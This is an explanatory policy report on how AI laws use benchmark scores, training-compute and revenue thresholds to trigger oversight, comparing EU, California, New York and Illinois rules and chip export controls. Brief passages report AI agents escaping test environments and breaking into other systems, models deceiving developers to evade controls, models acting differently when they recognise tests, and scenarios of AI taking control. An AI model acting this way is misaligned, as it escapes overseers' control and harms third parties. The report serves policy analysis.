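When answers vary too much for an answer key, developers often use another AI model to mark them. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks marked this way tended to rank models similarly even when they were supposed to measure different things. Part of the score probably comes from the marking method, so a regulator would have to check the marking model as well as the model being tested.

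### Ten attempts and a 50% cut-off

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 50% success on a hacking test. Two models each take the test ten times, and one succeeds 6 times and the other 2 times. The first scores above the threshold and the second below it, but a model's success rate over ten attempts can differ a lot from its rate over thousands. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with the result.

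| Result | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |

Both intervals include 50%. A model with a long-run success rate of 50% would succeed six or more times in ten attempts about 38% of the time, and two or fewer times about 5.5% of the time. The test also does not establish that the first model is better than the second. If both had a long-run success rate of 50%, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine.

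The law therefore has to settle what happens when the result is uncertain.

| The law catches a model if | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The observed rate is at least 50% | Caught | Not caught |
| The interval reaches 50% or more | Caught | Caught |
| The whole interval is above 50% | Not caught | Not caught |

The second rule is the cautious one, and it gives the developer a reason to run more attempts, since these narrow the interval and can clear a weak model. The third rule rewards the developer for running as few attempts as possible. Drafters who overlooked this could end up with a threshold that almost no model crosses. Existing practice would give them little help, since Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

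Fewer attempts are needed when a model is far from the cut-off. If the second model kept succeeding 20% of the time, 15 attempts would place it below 50%. The first model, at its 60% rate, would need about 110 attempts to be clearly above 50%. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens, so an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost at least $2,500 before discounts, and 110 attempts would cost about $275,000. A government can afford that for one test of one model, but not easily for every test of every new version.

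Repeating a test also gives no information about other tasks. A thousand attempts at The Last Ones would measure precisely how often a model takes over that one network.

The cut-off needs a justification. OpenAI uses 50% in a biology test that asks a model which of five candidates binds in a protein-binding problem. It reasons that biological projects have many steps and that one weak step can make the whole project fail, so the danger should grow sharply once a model gets most steps right. With five steps, a 50% success rate at each gives a 3% chance of finishing, and a 90% rate gives 59%. This is a good argument for a high cut-off, but not for 50% in particular. GPT-5.5 showed minimal ability on the test, so OpenAI did not have to defend the exact figure.

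### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that it no longer distinguishes them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. The rate was about 55% among benchmarks more than five years old and 43% among those less than two years old.

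Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how this happens. A question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, and loses value if those models have seen it in training, which is known as contamination:

usefulness of a question = closeness to the frontier × (1 − exposure)

Suppose every leading model can answer the same 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions. Only the other 20 distinguish between the models, and if 10 of those have leaked into training data, a regulator is relying on just 10 questions. Replacement questions become more expensive to write as models improve, because few people can write a question that the best model fails and prove the correct answer. Esposito and Zhang expect private companies to invest too little in this work, since much of the benefit goes to others.

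Contamination affects different kinds of threshold differently. It makes a model look more skilled than it is, so a trigger based on dangerous skills would catch some harmless models. On a safety test with a pass mark, a model that had memorised the right answers could get clearance it did not deserve. Developers would therefore have a reason to let safety test answers leak into their training data.

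Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports that the model saturated many of the company's most concrete tests. Anthropic therefore relied more on noisy trends in past results and on the impressions of staff who had used the model to assess its risks. It calls those impressions inherently subjective. A regulator that had adopted the same tests to avoid depending on experts would have needed experts once the model saturated them.

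Developers also decide which results the public sees. OpenAI no longer reports results on its easier hacking challenges, and it did not run the hardest set on GPT-5.5 Pro because the standard model had saturated it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares models at their highest effort settings, with safeguards generally switched on for some of them. Each choice is defensible, but together they make companies hard to compare. Anthropic also notes that each laboratory's CyScenarioBench score comes from a different set of tasks, although Irregular had confirmed to Epoch AI in June that the scores were comparable. A regulator would have to find out whether the tasks had changed or were different but equally hard.

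### Combining benchmarks into an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces dependence on any one test. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, then chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 3, both with a slope of 1, then a model that scores 88% on the easy one has a capability of about 2. A model that scores 50% on the hard one has a capability of 3. The index can rank the second model higher even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark, and it predicts that the first would score about 27% on the hard one. This works only if enough other models have been tested on both benchmarks to show how much harder one is.

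The formula is sensitive near the top of a scale. A rise from 95% to 98% on the easy benchmark adds about as much capability as a rise from 50% to 72%, so a few faulty questions can have a large effect. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore estimates the highest achievable score. It sets the ceiling at 95% on one benchmark because about 5% of the task descriptions were too vague, and at 65% on another because the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of the software flaws could be exploited in the required way. The exact ceiling did not affect the conclusions for the second benchmark, but Epoch AI suspects that the first is saturated even after the correction.

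Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index in this way. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

An index makes it harder to benefit from gaming a single test, and it can keep working as old benchmarks saturate if someone adds new ones. But it can't correct for a skill its benchmarks leave out. Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw, and there was no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Epoch AI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but it was less sure that the model was better at finding them. The surge in reported flaws might instead reflect higher spending.

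Like a compute threshold, a general index could miss a small model that is good only at designing pathogens. The scale also has no built-in point at which danger begins. Since new data can change the estimates for older models, a law would have to specify which edition of the index applies. Otherwise, a model could cross the threshold months after its release without having changed.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

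In April 2026, two new models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could carry out long attacks on simulated networks. Their early results were close. On AISI's expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time and GPT-5.5 66.7%, with a margin of error of about 16 points for GPT-5.5. On another test, The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 1 of 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. A legal threshold of 50% would have covered both models on the first test and neither on the second.

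Anthropic responded by giving Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI instead launched GPT-5.5 with additional safeguards and invited security professionals to apply for versions with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5, but the companies' written thresholds do not explain the difference. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading companies' policies. OpenAI's policy has two levels for hacking. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, and Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High. Anthropic's policy has had no threshold for hacking since February 2026, and the decision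 to restrict Mythos Preview did not come from the policy, according to the model's system card.

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore be High at OpenAI and still fall below the line at Google. They would convert such thresholds into a common unit:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

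A benchmark score mainly helps estimate the second term. The calculation also needs a factor for who can use the model. If a public release would add $100 million of expected harm a year, and limiting the model to vetted partners cut exposure to a tenth, expected harm would fall to $10 million with no change in the benchmark score. Anterola and colleagues stress that their inputs are illustrative guesses, so a regulator can use the method to identify what it needs to find out, but not yet to set a limit.

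Other companies' policies are not much easier to enforce. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve policies against 65 criteria from established risk management in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The study assessed only written policies, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

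OpenAI's decision that GPT-5.5 was below Critical also rested on judgement. In tests on widely used software, the model researched for several days and found credible leads, but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI took this as evidence for High and against Critical. It later also rated GPT-5.6 High, although it called the new models a meaningful step up in hacking ability.

Later tests made Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look less alike. Epoch AI found that some early comparisons had used a weaker, internal version of Mythos Preview, and that several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. On newer benchmarks, the version that Anthropic gave its partners was much better at exploiting flaws. AISI's May results also raised GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones to 3 of 10, though a different setup or luck could explain the increase. A regulator deciding in April would have seen two similar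 models, and might have judged Anthropic's caution excessive or OpenAI's launch reckless based on evidence that soon changed.

### Certification and scrutiny

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that no benchmark can certify a system built with deep learning, the method behind all of these models. A crash test works because engineers can use physics to predict the results of other crashes from it. If a car protects its passengers at 50 kilometres per hour, they can expect it to do so at lower speeds. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model gives one answer and not another, so good behaviour on tested questions is weak evidence of good behaviour on untested ones.

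In one hypothetical case, a regulator tests a talking toy with a set of requests in which every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no safe request does. A toy that had learned only to refuse requests containing that word would get full marks, but it would still explain how to build a bomb to a child who asked without using that word. A larger test would rule out that shortcut, but the regulator could not know which others remained.

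This objection is strong against a pass mark but weaker against a trigger for closer examination, because success on a test of dangerous skills is more informative than failure. One confirmed takeover of a network proves that a model can do it under those conditions, whatever the reason for its success. Ten failures prove much less, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%, and a larger computing budget might raise that rate. A law could therefore treat a high score as sufficient grounds for closer examination without treating a low score as clearance.

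Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it than in ordinary use, which further weakens a score as proof of safety. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. But models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use, so scores could still help to rank models. A regulator could use such a ranking to choose which model to examine first. A fixed pass mark would need more evidence, because it depends on how often a model misbehaves, not just on whether it misbehaves less than its rivals.

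Stanovsky and colleagues would instead require a person to approve what an AI system does in high-risk uses. That is practical in a hospital or a welfare office, where an employee can review each decision. It would not restrain a criminal who used a model to break into computers, so for that danger a regulator still needs a way to decide before release which models to examine.

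## The record of AI laws that use numerical thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide, before release, which models need attention. None of the five measures compared here uses pretraining loss, and only the EU's mentions benchmarks. The other four use the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations, which first appeared in a US executive order in October 2023. Algorithms have improved since then, so developers can now reach the same capability with much less compute.

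### Five laws and their thresholds

| Law | Proxy and value | What counts | Duty | Who can revise it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Operations used in training; no stages named | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government | Commerce Secretary | Revoked January 2025 |
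| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption; other criteria also apply | All training, including later stages and synthetic data | Notify, test, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Commission, by delegated act | In force; Commission can fine since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material changes | Publish model reports, report incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | Legislature, with yearly advice | In force since January 2026 |
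| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Similar to California's | Legislature | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Original run and later material changes | Similar, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Legislature | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

Only President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate, much lower compute threshold for biology models, which would have caught some of the small pathogen-design models that a general threshold misses. The Commerce Secretary could have updated the order's thresholds without asking Congress. But any president can revoke an executive order, and President Trump revoked this one on the first day of his second term.

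California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if that compute cost more than $100 million (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure but requires much less of developers.

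New York's act also began with a $100 million cost test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A law goes out of date faster if it covers only models that meet both a compute and a cost threshold. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $120 million and prices fall by 30% in a year, the same run then costs $84 million and is no longer covered, even though the model is just as capable. The final act dropped the cost test and adopted California's definition of a covered model.

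### How the EU's presumption works

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Article 51 says that officials should assess these capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. As a shortcut, it also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them.

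The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model is an exception, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

Rebuttal should become easier over time, because the legal definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, while the numerical threshold stays fixed. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations might have been among the best in 2024 and far behind by 2026. Its developer would still have to notify the Commission but would have a stronger case for being excused. The AI Office would have to judge that case, so correcting over-inclusion this way requires the expertise that the threshold was meant to save.

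The Commission can designate models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it, though this is only one factor in the decision. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

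The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure and add benchmarks through a delegated act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three. This process is much quicker than passing a new law. In September 2026, Ansari still listed the original figure.

Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 explain how to count the operations used in training. A developer estimates the total before its main pretraining run begins, including operations used to generate synthetic data and for later training. It can base the estimate on how long its chips run or on the model's design. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations may have used as many as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

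Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is easy to check but hard to justify as a measure of risk, because a user can sometimes remove a model's safeguards with very little training.

Ansari reports the researcher Carey's more basic criticism that the idea of systemic risk makes the Act uncertain and leaves private companies to define the most important risks. The threshold determines which companies must assess their models, but the Act is much less precise about what they should look for.

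### Compute and revenue in California

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is unusually clear about what it targets. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

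The law uses two proxies to decide who must address that risk. A company is a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or starts a training run that it intends to exceed that number. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a covered model, including the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally.

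Revenue is easy to check, but it measures a company's ability to bear the costs of the law, not the danger of its models. Under SB 53, a new laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales would not count as a large developer, even if it trained the biggest model in the world. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no civil penalty under it.

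The legislature chose to spare small companies for now. It acknowledged in its findings that models the law does not cover, such as those from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier, a question of fidelity. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify, all aspects of administrability. Pistillo and colleagues recommend pairing any compute threshold with a way to update it. Under SB 53, however, the department can only make recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to change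 the number.

### One model under each law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a general-purpose model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, using 4.5 × 10²⁵ for pretraining and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. It has never trained a larger model.

| Law | Is the model covered? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, before its revocation | No, unless it learned mainly from biological sequences | Nothing for this model |
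| EU AI Act | Yes, at six times the threshold | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| California, New York and Illinois | No, at 60% of the threshold | Nothing under these laws |

The executive order also required companies to report any data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. That would not necessarily have revealed this run. A data centre a fifth of that size, working at 40% of its theoretical speed, would finish in about 87 days:

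6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 2 × 10¹⁹) = 7.5 million seconds

If the company later adds 5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶. California explicitly counts reinforcement learning, so the model becomes a frontier model there. Under a law that counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler proposed, the total would still be 4.5 × 10²⁵.

The rules are less clear for synthetic data. Suppose the company instead uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to generate training material with an older model. The EU adds this to the total. California's list includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not synthetic data, so the company could argue that its total is still 6 × 10²⁵. No law in the table counts the compute that customers use to run the finished model, although this can greatly increase what the model can do.

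A second company that fine-tunes the original model would take on the developer's duties in the EU only if it used more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of the original amount. In California, it becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations.

If the first company also trains a model above 10²⁶, it becomes a large frontier developer, but California's duties to publish reports and disclose incidents still apply only to the larger model. SB 53's whistleblower rules, however, cover risks from any of the company's foundation models, so a safety employee who discovers that the 6 × 10²⁵ model could cause a catastrophe is legally protected when telling the Attorney General.

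### What Anthropic's disclosure means for coverage

Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If he counted compute as SB 53 does, then, as with the hypothetical model, California could not require a report on those models when Anthropic released them, or an incident report if one of them caused serious harm. The statute only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

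Anthropic may still be covered, because "most" implies that some models were larger, and one such model is enough to make it a frontier developer. It also publishes long system cards voluntarily. The gap matters more for a developer that keeps all its models below the threshold and prefers to publish nothing, because it would have no duties under SB 53, however capable its models were.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law would then cover more models, but if the most capable developers need the least compute, it might cover an inefficient company's mediocre model and miss a better one.

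California's law would cover the hypothetical model if the state adopted the 10²⁵ threshold that Anthropic has recommended since June. The EU already uses that number, so the largest developers would need to do little extra counting. The lower threshold would also cover weaker models from other companies, but companies with less than $500 million in revenue would have to submit only the short report and incident notices.

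Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because developers usually keep their training compute secret and McCandlish has no access to OpenAI's figures.

Even a lower threshold might not have been enough. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents that break into another company's computers without physically hurting anyone could easily fall outside all of these categories, even if training their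 model took 10²⁷ operations.

Lawmakers had narrowed these definitions on purpose. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the changes that softened the bill, including one that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. In September 2026, Newsom ordered experts to propose a wider definition that would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

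### Enforcement so far

Only one of the three state laws, California's, is in force, and there is little public evidence of how well it works. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing annual anonymised totals until 2027, so nobody outside government can yet say how many reports it has received.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A compute threshold cannot determine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so a court may have to make the case-by-case assessment that SB 53 avoids.

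Fines are small for companies of this size. The California bill originally allowed $10 million, but the final law allows at most $1 million per violation. New York cut its maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has the same limits as New York. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's limit for one violation.

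The EU's AI Office has gone further than the states. It began by sending requests for information in August. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems. The threshold helps the Commission establish that a developer has the heavier duties, but officials would still have to show that the developer's precautions were inadequate.

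Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, and the law sets requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the act, which is easier than deciding whether its models are safe.

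### Two frameworks at one company

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the state trusts them to design their precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

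Mowshowitz objects that companies can satisfy such a law on paper. He points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that a company will give the state one document and use another "for real".

The documents support part of this claim. Anthropic does have both a compliance framework and a voluntary policy. When it published the compliance framework in December 2025, it said the voluntary policy might go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, whereas the voluntary policy has had no threshold for hacking since February 2026.

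But SB 53 requires large developers to implement and comply with the frameworks they publish, and violations carry a penalty. Having two documents does not show that Anthropic failed to follow either. An investigator would have to compare what the company did before a release with what the compliance framework required.

The weakness of SB 53 is that the state sets no minimum for what a company must promise. A company can limit its legal framework to what it is certain to do and keep its more ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy that it can drop without penalty. SB 53 may even encourage this, because the Attorney General can enforce every promise in the legal framework. Officials would also have trouble finding violations. The statute gives them no right to inspect a company or test its models, so they depend mostly on whistleblowers and on what the company publishes.

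California may close some of these gaps. In November 2026, the governor released recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing at every stage of training and release (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The state has also passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors.

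### Chips designed to fit the limit

No government has yet enforced a threshold on AI models for long enough to see how developers respond. US controls on AI chips have a longer record. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export a chip to China if it reached two limits at once. The chip had to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, and to score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing:

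processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scored 4,992. It also reached the limit for data exchange. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged only 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the more powerful H100 in a similar way to make the H800.

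Slower connections are a handicap when thousands of chips train one model, but engineers can work around much of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek built one of the best open models of its time using chips that fell below one threshold and a training run that fell below the EU's. The European Commission would have had to designate such a model to apply the rules that the EU threshold triggers.

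The department revised its limits in October 2023. It dropped the condition on data exchange, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. To stop companies from combining many smaller chips, it also introduced performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips with a density of at least 5.92 needed a licence if they scored at least 1,600. A second tier of controls covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

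| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing performance | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Above the 2022 limits? | Yes | No | No |
| Above the 2023 limits? | Yes | Yes | No |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, 32 points below the second tier. It was much slower than an H100 at calculation, so the revised rule did reduce the processing power of the chip Nvidia offered. But the limits measured only processing, and the H20 could read from its own memory faster than an H100. That speed is especially useful for running finished models, which was becoming more important as companies adopted reasoning models.

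In April 2025, the department stopped relying on the numerical threshold and told Nvidia directly that the H20 would also need a licence. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July, after its chief executive met President Trump, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences.

The Commerce Department had specialists, physical products to measure and the power to rewrite its rule without Congress, yet it still took a year to close the first gap. An AI developer can redesign a training run more cheaply than Nvidia can redesign a chip, and American states would have to pass new legislation to respond. But most AI laws so far require only documents and tests, so developers have less to gain from staying below the threshold than Nvidia had from selling to China.

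### Acting without a threshold

The federal government took a different approach to AI models in 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

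Discretion was far quicker than legislation. The government removed two models from the market and allowed them back within 19 days, while the EU could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than two years after adopting the AI Act. Once a threshold exists, however, it applies to each new model immediately, whereas officials using discretion have to notice the model and decide what to do about it.

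The June action also used a power that the state laws do not grant. Even if both Anthropic models had used more than 10²⁶ operations, California could have demanded documents about them but not blocked their release. A transparency report would be of little use to a government that believed a model was about to cause serious harm. Under the November recommendations, California could order an emergency shutdown.

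It is unclear whether the withdrawal prevented any harm, since the government's testing centre seems to have had little influence on it. Outsiders have no published test for judging whether the restrictions were a sensible precaution or a mistake.

That also made the decision hard to predict. A company planning a run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations can work out its EU duties before it buys any computing time. Anthropic had no published threshold it could have used to predict the order of 12 June. One advantage of this uncertainty is that a company cannot design its model to fall just below an unannounced limit. But it may try to win over officials instead, which will be easier for a company with good access to the White House than for a new competitor.

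A company that disagrees with the European Commission can ask for a reassessment and go to the EU's courts. In California, the Attorney General has to prove a violation to a judge before a company pays anything. Companies have much less protection under American export controls, because Congress exempted them from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review of agency decisions. OpenAI had even less to challenge over GPT-5.6, since it had complied with a request rather than an order.

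The numerical chip limits come under the same export law, so a published threshold does not guarantee that a company can challenge a decision in court, but it does let others check the government's decisions. An engineer can calculate that the A800 scored 4,992 and ask why the government still allowed its export. By contrast, The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release any information about the framework on AI models.

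## Proposed ways to combine simple rules with closer assessment

In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of "pacing" AI, or controlling how fast the most capable systems arrive. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has agreed what this would involve and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready. Several proposals now combine a simple rule with expert judgement, but they differ greatly in how much they require of the regulator.

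### From a pause to a risk limit

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described four options for slowing AI development in the United States. The government would start with the easiest and move towards options that work better but are harder to run. It would use only one of the second and third options.

| Option | Example of the rule | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power must serve outside customers | That no training is under way |
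| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety work | How the company divides its compute and what it publishes |
| Cap on models used in AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Training dates and which models researchers use |
| Risk limit | Less than 1% existential risk per month | Estimates by outside risk assessors |

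The example shares in the second option leave a company 5% of its compute for everything else, including training its next model. The safety share could become a loophole, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would require the company to publish all the code and results from that share, with limited exceptions, so that auditors wouldn't have to judge each experiment. A company that used its safety share to make models more capable would then be giving its discoveries to competitors.

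In a later version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), companies would start by regularly reporting how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the reports. In the paper's example, a developer cuts research on more capable models from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. They think this is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more durable.

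Compute shares are harder to check than they look, because two developers could buy access to each other's models for research and both record the sales as outside use. The rule also affects companies unequally. A company with hundreds of millions of customers can easily reach 70%, while a new laboratory without a product would have to rent out its chips or leave them idle.

### Would simple rules be safer with a bad government?

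The AI Futures Project prefers a risk limit to its other three options, which are only proxies for risk. Under a risk limit, companies would benefit from jointly adopting safer algorithms, even if these were ten times less efficient. A compute share would not reward them for this. However, the project warns that subjective risk estimates leave room for government incompetence or malice.

A 1% monthly risk of catastrophe adds up to about 11% over a year. Even if the true monthly risk were 3%, there would be about a 69% chance of no catastrophe that year, so an official could not tell from a quiet year whether the assessor had been right. An incompetent agency might therefore keep using a bad assessor, and a malicious one could choose whichever assessor gave the answer it wanted.

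Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on safety cases, in which a company has to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Because there would be strong pressure to keep developing AI, auditors would probably accept weak arguments, and companies would continue as before with the auditors' approval. Judging each release would also come too late if thieves had already stolen the methods for building the model.

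As a stopgap, Westover suggests simple restrictions, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. The AI Futures Project also puts simple rules first. Both assume that somebody will develop better risk assessment in the meantime, but simple rules do nothing to guarantee this.

Simple rules protect better against incompetence than against malice. Officials need little skill to apply a nine-month limit, although they can still choose a bad number or keep the limit for too long. A malicious government could set the required customer share just above what a company it disliked could reach, or grant exceptions only to its friends. Publishing the rule would make such favouritism easier to see but would not prevent it.

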